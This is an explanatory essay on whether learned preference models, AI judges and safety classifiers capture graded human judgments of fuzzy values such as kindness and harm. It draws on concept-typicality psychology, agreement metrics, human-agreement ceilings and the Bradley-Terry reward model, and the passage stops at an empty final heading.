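# Whether learned preference models capture graded human judgments of fuzzy values

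## What are fuzzy values, and what makes a judgment of them graded?

A fuzzy value, such as kindness, fairness or harmfulness, applies by degree and has no sharp definition. People use these words confidently but would struggle to say where any of them stops applying. AI developers now train models to reproduce human judgments of such values and use those models to shape how chatbots answer. Whether the models learn the degrees depends partly on what a graded judgment is, a question psychologists have studied since the 1970s.

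Suppose Ana's father has died and five friends text her. Five other people rate each text for kindness, from 0 (not at all kind) to 100 (as kind as a text could be). The ratings below are made up but should look plausible.

| Text to Ana | Five people's ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. I'm bringing dinner Thursday and you don't have to talk." | 92, 95, 88, 94, 91 | 92 |
| "Cat's fed, bins are out. Key's under the pot." | 90, 91, 85, 90, 89 | 89 |
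| "Sorry for your loss." | 60, 55, 65, 50, 70 | 60 |
| "He's in a better place now." | 95, 20, 85, 15, 85 | 60 |
| "At least he was old." | 10, 15, 5, 20, 10 | 12 |

People can produce numbers like these without a definition of kindness, and a dictionary definition would not help the raters who disagree about the fourth text.

Several kinds of model now do this rating in bulk. A reward model is a language model retrained on human judgments to give any answer a single score. Most of those judgments are choices between two answers, which a formula converts into scores. Developers then use the reward model to train the model the public will talk to. That second model writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the second model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over many prompts, usually with a penalty that stops the second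 model from drifting too far from its starting point, and no person looks at most of the scores. An AI judge is a general language model instructed in words to rate an answer or pick the better of two. A safety classifier is a model trained to label requests or answers as harmful or harmless. It typically gives a probability of harm, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which the system blocks the text.

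### Typicality and family resemblance

In the older, classical theory of concepts, a word stands for a list of conditions. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried adult man. Anyone who meets these conditions is a bachelor, and nobody is more of a bachelor than anyone else.

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people judge some members of everyday categories to be better examples than others. When she asked people to rate how good an example of a fruit various things were, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), apples scored 1.3, figs 4.7 and olives 6.2. *Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) reviews the work that followed and reports that people find such ratings easy to give. The ratings also predict other behaviour. People take longer to confirm that a pomegranate is a fruit than that an apple is, and they make more mistakes with less typical items.

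Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for the source of these ratings. They took six categories, including furniture, vehicles and weapons, with 20 members each, and had 400 students each list the attributes of a few items. They weighted each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then scored each item by adding up the weights of its attributes. Almost no attribute belonged to all 20 members of a category. The scores ranked the items in nearly the same order as other people's typicality ratings, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons (1 would be an identical order). Rosch and Mervis used Ludwig Wittgenstein's term "family resemblance" for this pattern, in which each member shares attributes with several others but few or none are common to all.

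Rosch and Mervis found that the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. This explains why people insist that a definition must exist. Someone who hears "vehicle" and thinks of cars and trucks will feel sure that all vehicles share an essence. It is easy to make the same mistake about kindness, because the texts that come to mind first tend to share a warm tone, an expression of sympathy and an offer of help, while the text about the cat has only the help. But Rosch and Mervis studied names of physical things, so applying their result to values is an assumption, though a natural one.

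### Prototypes, remembered examples and boundaries

Psychologists have explained how people sort things into categories in several ways, and the explanations put the best case in different places.

On the prototype account, a person stores a summary of a category's central case and compares each new item with it. In a simple example from Laurence and Margolis, "bird" has six features: it flies, sings, lays eggs, is small, nests in trees and eats insects. An item gains a point for each feature it shares and loses one for each it lacks. A robin scores 6. A chicken, which they credit only with laying eggs, scores 1 − 5 = −4. The same score can determine both whether an item passes the cut-off for being a bird and how typical a bird it is.

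Exemplar theory assumes that people compare a new object with their memories of all previous examples from each relevant category (Ashby and Rosedahl, 2017), rather than with a summary of the category. In *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory*, Ashby and Rosedahl call it the most prominent theory of categorisation for over 30 years. A rater who thinks this way would judge "He's in a better place now" by the times someone said it to her or to people she knows.

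According to a boundary account, people learn the line between categories. They judge an item by which side it falls on, and they are more confident the further it is from the line. The clearest example of a kind text could then be an extreme one, far from anything unkind, whereas in the prototype account the best example is in the middle of the category.

The accounts overlap, since one can draw category boundaries by assigning every possible item to its nearest prototype. Experiments have not settled which account best describes judgments of a value like kindness. Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar report in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* that earlier experiments comparing prototypes with exemplars had relied almost entirely on artificial categories of simplified stimuli. They used types of rock instead, which are natural categories, but classifying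 rocks is still very different from judging the kindness of a condolence.

### Typical is not the same as belonging

A low typicality rating does not necessarily mean that an item belongs to its category only in part. A penguin is an atypical bird, but it is entirely a bird. Similarly, Douven, Wenmackers and colleagues (2017) point out in *Measuring Graded Membership* that people regard crimson as fully red, even though it is less typically red than scarlet.

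In 1983, Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman asked people to rate how well different members represented categories with familiar definitions, such as odd and even numbers. People rated 8 a better even number than 34 and were quicker to confirm that it was even. Yet when asked directly, the same people unanimously said that being even is all or nothing. Typicality ratings therefore cannot by themselves show that a category has blurred edges. Laurence and Margolis suggest that the ratings may reflect how many of the usual signs of membership an item shows. People can treat grey hair and home-baked biscuits as signs that someone is a grandmother, for example, without thinking that these are part of what makes her one.

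In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, the psychologist James Hampton (2024) accepts the objection, although he has defended prototypes throughout his career. A crime can be strictly defined and still have more and less typical cases. His example of a strict definition is receiving stolen goods, where a jury must be sure that the accused had the property, that it was stolen and that the accused knew it was stolen. Similarly, when someone builds a classifier from a written policy on harm, raters may find some violations more typical than others even if the policy draws a sharp line.

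However, how typical an example seems can affect whether people place it in a category, even when the category has a simple rule. The University of Wisconsin–Madison described experiments by the psychologist Gary Lupyan in which a sizeable minority thought 400 was a better even number than 798. People also systematically mistook numbers like 798 for odd, even though they knew that only the last digit matters.

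Rating scales can also blur the distinction between a poor example of a category and a non-member. The bottom of Rosch and Mervis's seven-point scale covered both a very poor example and something that "is not a member at all", so a penguin and a teapot could both be rated 7 as birds. Their instructions did separate typicality from liking, telling raters that one may prefer to own a Pekinese and still think a retriever the "doggier" dog.

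### Where vagueness comes from

If typicality and membership differ, they might need separate explanations. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, argues that they do not, and derives both from one quantity, the similarity *s* between an item and the prototype. Typicality *T* simply rises with *s*. For membership, a person says yes when *s* passes a threshold, and the threshold shifts somewhat between people and between occasions. The degree of membership *M* at similarity *s* is then the chance that the threshold lies below *s*:

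*M*(*s*) = P(threshold < *s*)

When thresholds follow a bell curve, *M* follows an S-curve as *T* increases. *M* stays near 0 for clear non-members, rises through the borderline cases and levels off near 1, while *T* keeps rising. Robins and penguins are both on the flat upper part of the curve, so everyone calls both of them birds, even though robins are more typical. Hampton tested this on judgments of 482 items in 17 categories. He plotted average typicality against the share of people who said yes, and the S-curve fitted well.

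Those judgments came from *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978), in which thirty students answered the same 540 questions in two sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers in both sessions. They disagreed with each other about borderline items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers from one session to the next.

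This second finding affects how to interpret any percentage. In Hampton's example, 60% of a sample call chess a sport. Each person might be unsure and say yes with a probability of 0.6, or 60% might be convinced that it is a sport and 40% convinced that it is not. When asked repeatedly, people contradicted themselves less often than they contradicted one another, which suggests a mixture of the two.

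Hampton reports exceptions to the single-scale account. People rate whales higher for typicality as fish than for membership in the category, and seahorses higher for membership than for typicality, apparently because they defer to biologists about membership but judge typicality by resemblance. Furniture and other artefacts show the smooth curve. No comparable experts decide what counts as kindness, so it should behave more like furniture. Harm is less clear, since doctors and courts have some authority over what counts as harm.

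Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee, who work on the semantics of natural language, offer a rival definition of degree. On their definition, Alma is an adult to degree 0.6 if 60% of the acceptable ways of drawing a line through the borderline cases of "adult" put her among the adults. A line is acceptable only if it respects the order of the cases, so it can't include Alma and leave out Bob if Bob is more adult. Douven and colleagues tested the idea on shades between blue and green. They used the location of typical blues and greens to predict how blue each shade should be, and people's ratings supported the predictions. But the order of the shades follows from the known geometry of colour. Hampton asks where the order would come from for fruit, which has no physical scale, and answers that it could only come from similarity to the prototype. His question applies at least as strongly to kindness.

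Hampton argues that people tolerate vague words because they learn them from clear cases and rarely see them used for borderline ones. In his view, people store the centre of a category and sense vagueness when they try to guess what other speakers would say and find no consensus. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold instead that a sharp line exists but people don't know where it is. Hampton objects that nothing in the way people use "tall" could have tied the word to one exact height. In a 2012 experiment, he and his colleagues found that people were no more consistent when asked what is clearly a member of a category than when asked what is a member.

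### Degree, typicality, spread and preference strength

The ratings of Ana's texts contain or could be mistaken for several different quantities, and studies of AI models often measure one of these but describe it as another.

Degree is how far a value applies to one item, as rated by a person or a model, such as the 92 for the offer of dinner. A rating can differ from membership in a class, which Hampton illustrates with high notes on a piano. Everyone calls the top two keys high, so both are full members of the class, but one is still higher than the other. A rating of kindness may work like pitch, while the answer to "is this text kind, yes or no?" works like membership, so two texts that everyone calls kind can still get different ratings. Some words also have scales with no top. In *Gradable nouns as concepts without prototypes*, de Vries (2018) puts "tall" among the words with no upper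 limit and hence no prototype, because nothing is as tall as a thing can be. She classifies "dangerous" as having a minimum but no maximum, and "safe" as having a maximum. A classifier that scores harm and one that scores safety may therefore not be measuring the same scale from opposite ends.

Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. The text about the cat is an atypical kind message, much as a penguin is an atypical bird. All five raters find it very kind, but few people asked to imagine a kind message to the bereaved would think of it. "Sorry for your loss" is a very typical condolence but only moderately kind, so it matters which category the question names. For some words, the extreme case is also the most typical. A bully becomes a better example of a bully as he gets more aggressive, although Hampton notes that past some point "psychopath" may be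 the better word. Kindness could have a similar turning point, and a friend who phones six times a day might be past it.

Spread is how far apart different people's judgments of the same item are. "Sorry for your loss" and "He's in a better place now" both have an average rating of 60. Ratings of the first fall within 20 points of each other, while ratings of the second span 80 points, presumably because some raters are religious and some are not. Individual raters consider only the first middling. As with chess, a safety classifier's 0.6 probability that a request is harmful could mean moderate harm, disagreement among people, or the model's own uncertainty about a case on which people would agree.

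Preference strength is how much better a person finds one item than another, which vote counts don't measure. All five raters scored the offer of dinner above the text about the cat, but each by only two to four points. The offer of dinner beat "He's in a better place now" by only four votes to one, but two of those four raters put it more than 70 points ahead. Someone who saw only the votes would conclude that the first comparison was more decisive, although its scores were nearly tied.

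## How is agreement between a model and people measured?

Researchers usually compare a model with people by having both judge the same items and summarizing the results in one number. Which model comes out ahead can depend on the number they choose. Suppose people and two models rate the same four replies for kindness.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 90 | 80 | 50 | 10 |
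| Model X | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| Model Y | 80 | 90 | 50 | 10 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the item people prefer. Four replies, A to D, make six pairs. Model X orders all six correctly, and model Y orders five correctly because it scores B above A. Pairwise accuracy ignores how strong each preference is. People rated A and B 10 points apart, but Y's mistake lowers its accuracy as much as a mistake about A and D would, even though those are 80 points apart.

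Rank correlation compares the two orderings as a whole. Spearman's version uses the difference *d* between an item's rank in one list and its rank in the other, for *n* items:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. X scores 1. Y ranks two replies one place away from where people rank them, so it scores 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Rank correlation tests whether the model's degrees are in the right order, but not whether the degrees themselves are right.

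To measure how close a model's ratings are to people's, researchers can use the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the two. X's ratings are off by 30, 25, 0 and 35 points, or 22.5 on average, while Y's are off by 5 on average. X therefore ranks the replies better than Y, but its ratings are much less accurate. X is the better choice for a developer who only wants to pick the kindest reply, but Y is better for blocking every reply rated below 30, since X would let D through.

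Applying the same calculation to the gaps between replies' scores tests how well a model captures the strength of people's preferences. People rate A 80 points higher than D, while X rates it 15 points higher. Over the six pairs, X's gaps differ from people's by 37 points on average, and Y's differ by 10.

The more familiar Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, hardly distinguishes the models, since both score 0.97. It misses X's main fault, which is that its scores are too close together, because stretching a scale uniformly doesn't change the correlation. Someone with enough human ratings to fit a line could stretch X's scores to 98, 71, 44 and 17, which would cut its mean error to 7.5. Some errors of degree therefore come only from the units used. Reward models' scores have no natural units, so their mean error is meaningful only after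 such a fit.

All these formulas work equally well on typicality ratings, but they test typicality only if someone asked the raters for it.

Most safety benchmarks do not measure degree. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

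### People who rank alike but rate differently

People also differ in how they use a scale. In *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), four raters with experience of disability judged 175 chatbot prompts for harm to disabled people, from 1 to 5. The raters' median ratings ran from 2 to 4, but they ranked the twelve categories of harm, such as stereotyping and dangerous advice, almost identically (rank correlation 0.99). A model that copied the harshest rater would therefore have a large mean error against the mildest, even though the two raters barely disagree about which categories are worse.

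The 0.99 figure is for averages over at least ten prompts per category, and the raters agreed much less about single cases. When two of them labelled each of 525 chatbot responses as harmful or safe, they disagreed on 27%.

### Allowing for chance

Raw agreement is hard to interpret because some of it is luck. Two raters who each call 90% of texts harmless, entirely at random, will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance,

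κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The DisaBench raters' labels had an average kappa of 0.31, which fell to 0.09 for responses involving pity.

Two models can match people about equally often but have different kappas, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority preference of three experts 75.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it 73.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.27. These figures imply that Gemini would have matched the experts about 64% of the time by chance, compared with about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking. Both kappas are rough estimates because they are based on only 100 comparisons.

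Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and can be used when some ratings are missing. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, it can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa on yes-or-no labels measures whether people and models put items in the same class, whereas alpha on a rating scale comes closer to measuring whether they agree on degree. When alpha is computed only on people's ratings, a low value suggests that those ratings vary widely. A consistently harsh rater also lowers alpha, which helps explain why it was only 0.63 for the DisaBench prompt ratings.

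Both coefficients can be misleadingly low when nearly every item deserves the same rating, because little disagreement is expected by chance and a few errors can exceed it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with AI judges of commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe changes to code. On messages where all six human raters gave the same score for explaining the reason for a change, the judges' alphas ranged from −0.33 to 0.30 because the lopsided scores lowered them.

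### Comparing probabilities and distributions

Some models give a probability instead of a rating. Such a model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people judge that way. Across all the pairs where a calibrated reward model gives the first answer a 70% chance of winning, people choose the first answer 70% of the time. Calibration therefore depends on how people's votes divide, not on how strongly each person feels.

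A model can look calibrated overall because its errors cancel out. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain in two kinds of conditions, when it rains 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other. The forecasts look right when pooled. Similarly, a safety classifier could look calibrated while being too strict about medical questions and too lenient about insults. A model that gives every pair a 50% chance is also perfectly calibrated if the answers are in random order, but it is useless. When Thies and colleagues tested reward models, calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with accuracy.

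The Brier score penalises the uninformative model too. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. If a share *q* of people call a text kind and the model says *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Lower scores are better, but the second term comes from disagreement among people, so no model can remove it. When 80% of people call a text kind, a model that assigns a probability of 0.8 to "kind" scores 0.16, while a model that assigns 1 or 0.6 scores 0.20.

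Total variation compares whole distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares that people and the model give to each possible rating. With the kindness scale divided into thirds, 40% of the people who rated "He's in a better place now" gave it a low rating, 60% a high one and nobody a middling one. A model that rates the text 60 every time matches their average exactly, so its error on degree is zero. But its total variation is ½(0.4 + 1 + 0.6) = 1, the worst possible, because it always gives a middling rating, which nobody gave. Total variation therefore tests spread directly. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) goes further and trains AI judges to predict how people's preferences divide.

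### The human ceiling

No model can match everyone when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one of two answers, a model does best by always choosing that answer, and it will match a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. Two randomly chosen people will match each other only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Agreement between people is therefore only a lower bound on the highest agreement a model can reach with them.

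*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports that the labellers who produced its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The best possible reward model would have matched a labeller between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement was spread across comparisons. The figure would be 84% if every comparison had divided labellers to the same degree, since 73% agreement would then imply splits of about 84 to 16. It would be 73% if some comparisons had been unanimous and the rest had split labellers evenly.

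The ceiling also depends on the value. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, annotators agreed on 70% of comparisons for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. A model with 75% accuracy might be close to the ceiling on helpfulness, but would have plenty of room to improve on harmlessness.

A second limit is that researchers ask few people. A share *p* estimated from *m* people has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*). If 60% of the population prefers an answer, the share among five labellers will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, and the majority of the five will favour the less popular answer 32% of the time. Adding labellers helps. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three labellers agreed 77% of the time. Estimating the spread of judgments takes more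 people than estimating the average. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that estimates of how polarised raters are improve little beyond about 20 raters per item.

For ratings, researchers can estimate the ceiling by splitting the raters of each item into two random halves and correlating the halves' averages. A standard formula converts the result into the reliability *r* of a single rating, and the highest correlation any model could have with the average of *k* ratings is then

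√(*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) used people's ratings of how safe places looked in pictures, and *r* was only 0.138. With the median of five ratings per image, the formula gives a ceiling of 0.67 on the model's correlation. The actual correlation was about 0.26, so noisy ratings explain only part of why it was low.

### Comparing a model with one more person

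It is easier to agree with an average rating than with one person's, because an average smooths out individual quirks. Scoring a model against the average and people against each other therefore favors the model, and He and colleagues found that this can make AI judges seem superhuman. They had people and GPT-4 rate how well commit messages explained the reason for a change. On the half of the messages that people disagreed about most, GPT-4's alpha with the median human rating was 0.63, while the raters' alpha with each other was 0.40. When the researchers instead compared each rater with the median of the other five, the raters' alpha rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's lead was no longer statistically significant. Over all the messages, people scored slightly higher than GPT-4, at 0.78 compared with 0.75. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64.

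Selecting disputed items also distorts the comparison, because the people whose disagreement made an item disputed are bound to agree poorly on it. GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat people on disputed summaries of code, but when He and colleagues replaced the model with a held-out human, that person appeared to beat the others by a similar margin. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models' correlations with human ratings fall substantially on answers of similar quality and on answers that divide annotators. Some of this fall would presumably occur with a human in the model's place, since there is little difference to detect between answers of similar quality.

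Another approach expresses a model's agreement as the number of people whose average rating would agree with the group's equally well. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge correlated with the group's average rating better than 29 of 36 participants did, but only about as well as the average of two randomly chosen participants.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether a model can replace human raters. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. For each rater in turn, they count how often the model is at least as close to the remaining raters as that person is, and how often the person is at least as close as the model. A statistical test then determines whether the model beats that rater, with a small allowance because the model is cheaper. The model passes if it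 beats at least half the raters. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models they tried passed with at least one type of prompt.

That version needs the same people to rate all the items, which large projects rarely manage. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. They draw three human ratings of each item, replace one at random with the model's, and see whether alpha falls. By default, a model passes if they can show that it adds less than 10% to the disagreement. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, 35% of the model-dataset pairs passed, but no model passed on the datasets for hate speech or persuasion. With the best prompt for each pair, 47% passed.

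A pass is evidence that the model preserves what raters have in common, which may be very little. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. A model can also pass while reducing the spread of the panel's ratings. In 49 of the 71 passes with the standard prompt, the panel agreed more with the model in it than without it, as one would expect if the model gave the consensus view more reliably than a person does. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter variant that fails a model for making the panel too uniform. They also ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups on ratings of chatbot safety. Three of the four models that passed on the full pool of raters failed for Latinx raters.

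### When one person would accept several ratings

All these comparisons assume that each rater has one answer in mind. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that a rater may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable, depending on how they read a vague instruction. If they must choose one, the data will not record that they would have accepted the other.

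Suppose raters must label a comment either "toxic" or "not toxic", and 65% choose "toxic". In one case, those 65% accept only "toxic" and the other 35% accept only "not toxic". In another, 50% accept only "toxic", 20% accept only "not toxic", and 30% accept both and split evenly when forced to choose, so 80% accept "toxic" as a reasonable label. A moderator who removes any comment that at least 70% would accept as toxic should keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of the forced choices can tell such cases apart.

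Guerdan and colleagues therefore propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, then comparing how often people accept each answer with how often the model does across repeated responses. This can change which judge looks best. In a toxicity task with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small second to last when raters had to choose one answer. Judged by the answers raters would accept, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. However, they had no human ratings collected this way, so they assumed various rates at which people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The size of the reversal depends on the assumed rate.

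A simpler remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Without the tie option, many of the disagreements over ties would probably have looked like opposite preferences.

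## What does a score learned from simple choices mean?

When a reward model learns from choices between two answers, its training data usually record only which answer was chosen. The choices are usually converted into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores.

### From choices to scores

The rule comes from ranking players in tournaments. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Each player has a positive strength γ, and player 1 beats player 2 with probability γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂). A player three times as strong as an opponent therefore wins three games out of four.

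A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so it is easier to work with the logarithm of strength. Let the score be *r* = ln γ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by γ₁ gives

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the scores are equal.

In a reward model, the players are answers to the same prompt. Developers take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with a layer that outputs one number, and run the model on each answer together with its prompt. If the winner scores *r*_w and the loser *r*_l, the model gave the rater's choice a probability of σ(*r*_w − *r*_l). Treating the choices as independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Training looks for the weights that make this product as large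 as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign gives a loss to minimise:

*L* = −Σ ln σ(*r*_w − *r*_l)

A pair with equal scores adds 0.69 to the loss. If the winner's score is 2.2 higher than the loser's, the pair adds 0.11, and if it is 2.2 lower, the pair adds 2.30. Each training step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, the push is proportional to 1 − σ(*r*_w − *r*_l), so it shrinks as the winner's lead grows.

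### What the gap between two scores means

Suppose many people judge the same pair and a share *p* of them choose the first answer. If the first answer leads by *d*, the average loss is

−*p* ln σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − σ(*d*))

The slope of this curve is σ(*d*) − *p*, so the loss is lowest where σ(*d*) = *p*, which means

*d* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds. An even split gives a gap of 0, a 75% choice rate gives 1.10, 90% gives 2.20 and 99% gives 4.60.

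Because gaps between scores add up, the model makes predictions about pairs that nobody compared. If 75% of people choose A over B and 75% choose B over C, it predicts that 90% will choose A over C. People's actual choices may differ. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce preferences that go round in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Five answers have ten pairwise choice rates, but the model has only four independent gaps to match them with. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when the rates don't fit, training targets the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted rates are closest to the real ones. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more.

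Predictions based on lopsided choices can also change a lot when the observed rates change slightly. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives an example of a dataset in which A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 2% of the time. The formula then implies that A beats C 67% of the time. If A beat B 98% of the time instead, the formula would imply that A beats C only 50% of the time.

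Only the differences between scores count, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to the scores of all answers to just one prompt would change nothing either. A condolence that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily kinder than an apology that scores 2. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for comparing answers to different prompts as well, which would help put their scores on one scale.

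A score of zero also does not separate good answers from bad ones, because a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). For example, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reproduces a conversation from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic, in which a user asks for pranks to play on a "nerd" at school. The rater chose an answer that suggests tricking someone gullible out of a wallet or phone over one that suggests filling the pupil's locker with dog mess. Both answers are unkind, but the data record only which one the rater preferred.

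### Why a gap is not preference strength

All five people who rated the texts to Ana slightly preferred the offer of dinner to the text about the cat, so they would vote for it unanimously. σ(*d*) reaches 1 only when *d* is infinite, so no finite gap is the best fit for this pair alone. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about any answer that always wins. By contrast, the four-to-one vote for the offer of dinner over "He's in a better place now" gives a gap of only 1.39, even though two of the raters had a very strong preference.

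Fitting all five texts together removes the infinite gap, but the remaining gaps are still the wrong size. The scores below are the best fit if each person chooses between every pair of texts according to their own ratings, with a tie counting as half a win for each text. The zero point is arbitrary.

| Text to Ana | Average rating | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|
| Offer of dinner | 92 | 3.0 |
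| Cat and bins | 89 | 1.1 |
| "He's in a better place now." | 60 | 0.0 |
| "Sorry for your loss." | 60 | −0.7 |
| "At least he was old." | 12 | −2.7 |

The scores are finite because, however one divides the texts into two groups, some text in each group beat a text in the other at least once. Ford proved in 1957 that this condition is sufficient, as Fang and colleagues describe. "He's in a better place now" provides the links between the groups, since it beat the offer of dinner once and lost once to "At least he was old."

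The three-point difference between the offer of dinner and the text about the cat becomes a gap of 1.9 in the learned scores. The 48-point difference between "Sorry for your loss" and "At least he was old" becomes a gap of 2.1, which is only slightly larger. "He's in a better place now" also scores higher than "Sorry for your loss", even though their averages are the same, because three of the five people preferred it.

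Ranking options by how often they win can reverse the order of their averages, and more data won't correct this. *AnyRank* (2026) gives a simulated example in which one option always earns 0.8 or 0.9, while another earns 1 on 70% of tries and 0 on the rest. The first has the higher average (0.85 versus 0.7), but the second wins about 70% of their contests, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks it higher.

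### When choice rates do reveal strength

Choice rates can reveal preference strength if people make more mistakes when two answers are close in value. Sun and colleagues assume that each answer has a true value, that each rater perceives this value with some error, and that the rater picks whichever answer seems better. These errors are more likely to reverse the order of two answers when their true values are close. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution with the same width for every pair, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley-Terry model.

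If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, we get the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The two models translate the same choices into different strengths. A 99% choice rate implies a gap 4.2 times as large as a 75% choice rate does on the logistic curve, but only 3.4 times as large on the normal curve.

The assumption of equal width is harder to defend. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. People rarely misjudge an obvious misspelling, however little they care about it, so nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases. The Bradley-Terry model would therefore treat the two improvements as equally important.

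Whitfill and Slocum also collected over 25,000 judgments of how much raters would pay for the better of two answers. The amounts were more concentrated around the centre than a logistic distribution would be, which they take as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This is weak evidence, because the model's assumption concerns errors in judging a given pair, not how preference strengths vary across pairs. In their other, more informative test, a model trained on plain choices predicted new payments with more than twice the squared error of one trained on payments, although some of that difference could come from the arbitrary units of the first model's scores.

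Sun and colleagues argue that developers can do without strength, since a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. That is enough for picking the best of several answers. But when developers use the scores to train another model, the sizes of the gaps matter too. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, give the formula for the ideal result of such training when a penalty limits how far the model can drift:

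new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × *e*^(*r*/τ)

Here τ sets the strength of the penalty. If τ is 1, a gap of 1.10 triples the odds of the better answer relative to the worse one, and a gap of 2.20 multiplies them by nine. A large gap therefore changes the trained model a lot, even if the preference behind it is trivial.

The strength of a preference also matters when improving some answers makes others worse. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one chatbot avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, while another has slightly better style on two other prompts. The second wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only choices can always find the best chatbot.

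### How degree can emerge from one label per pair

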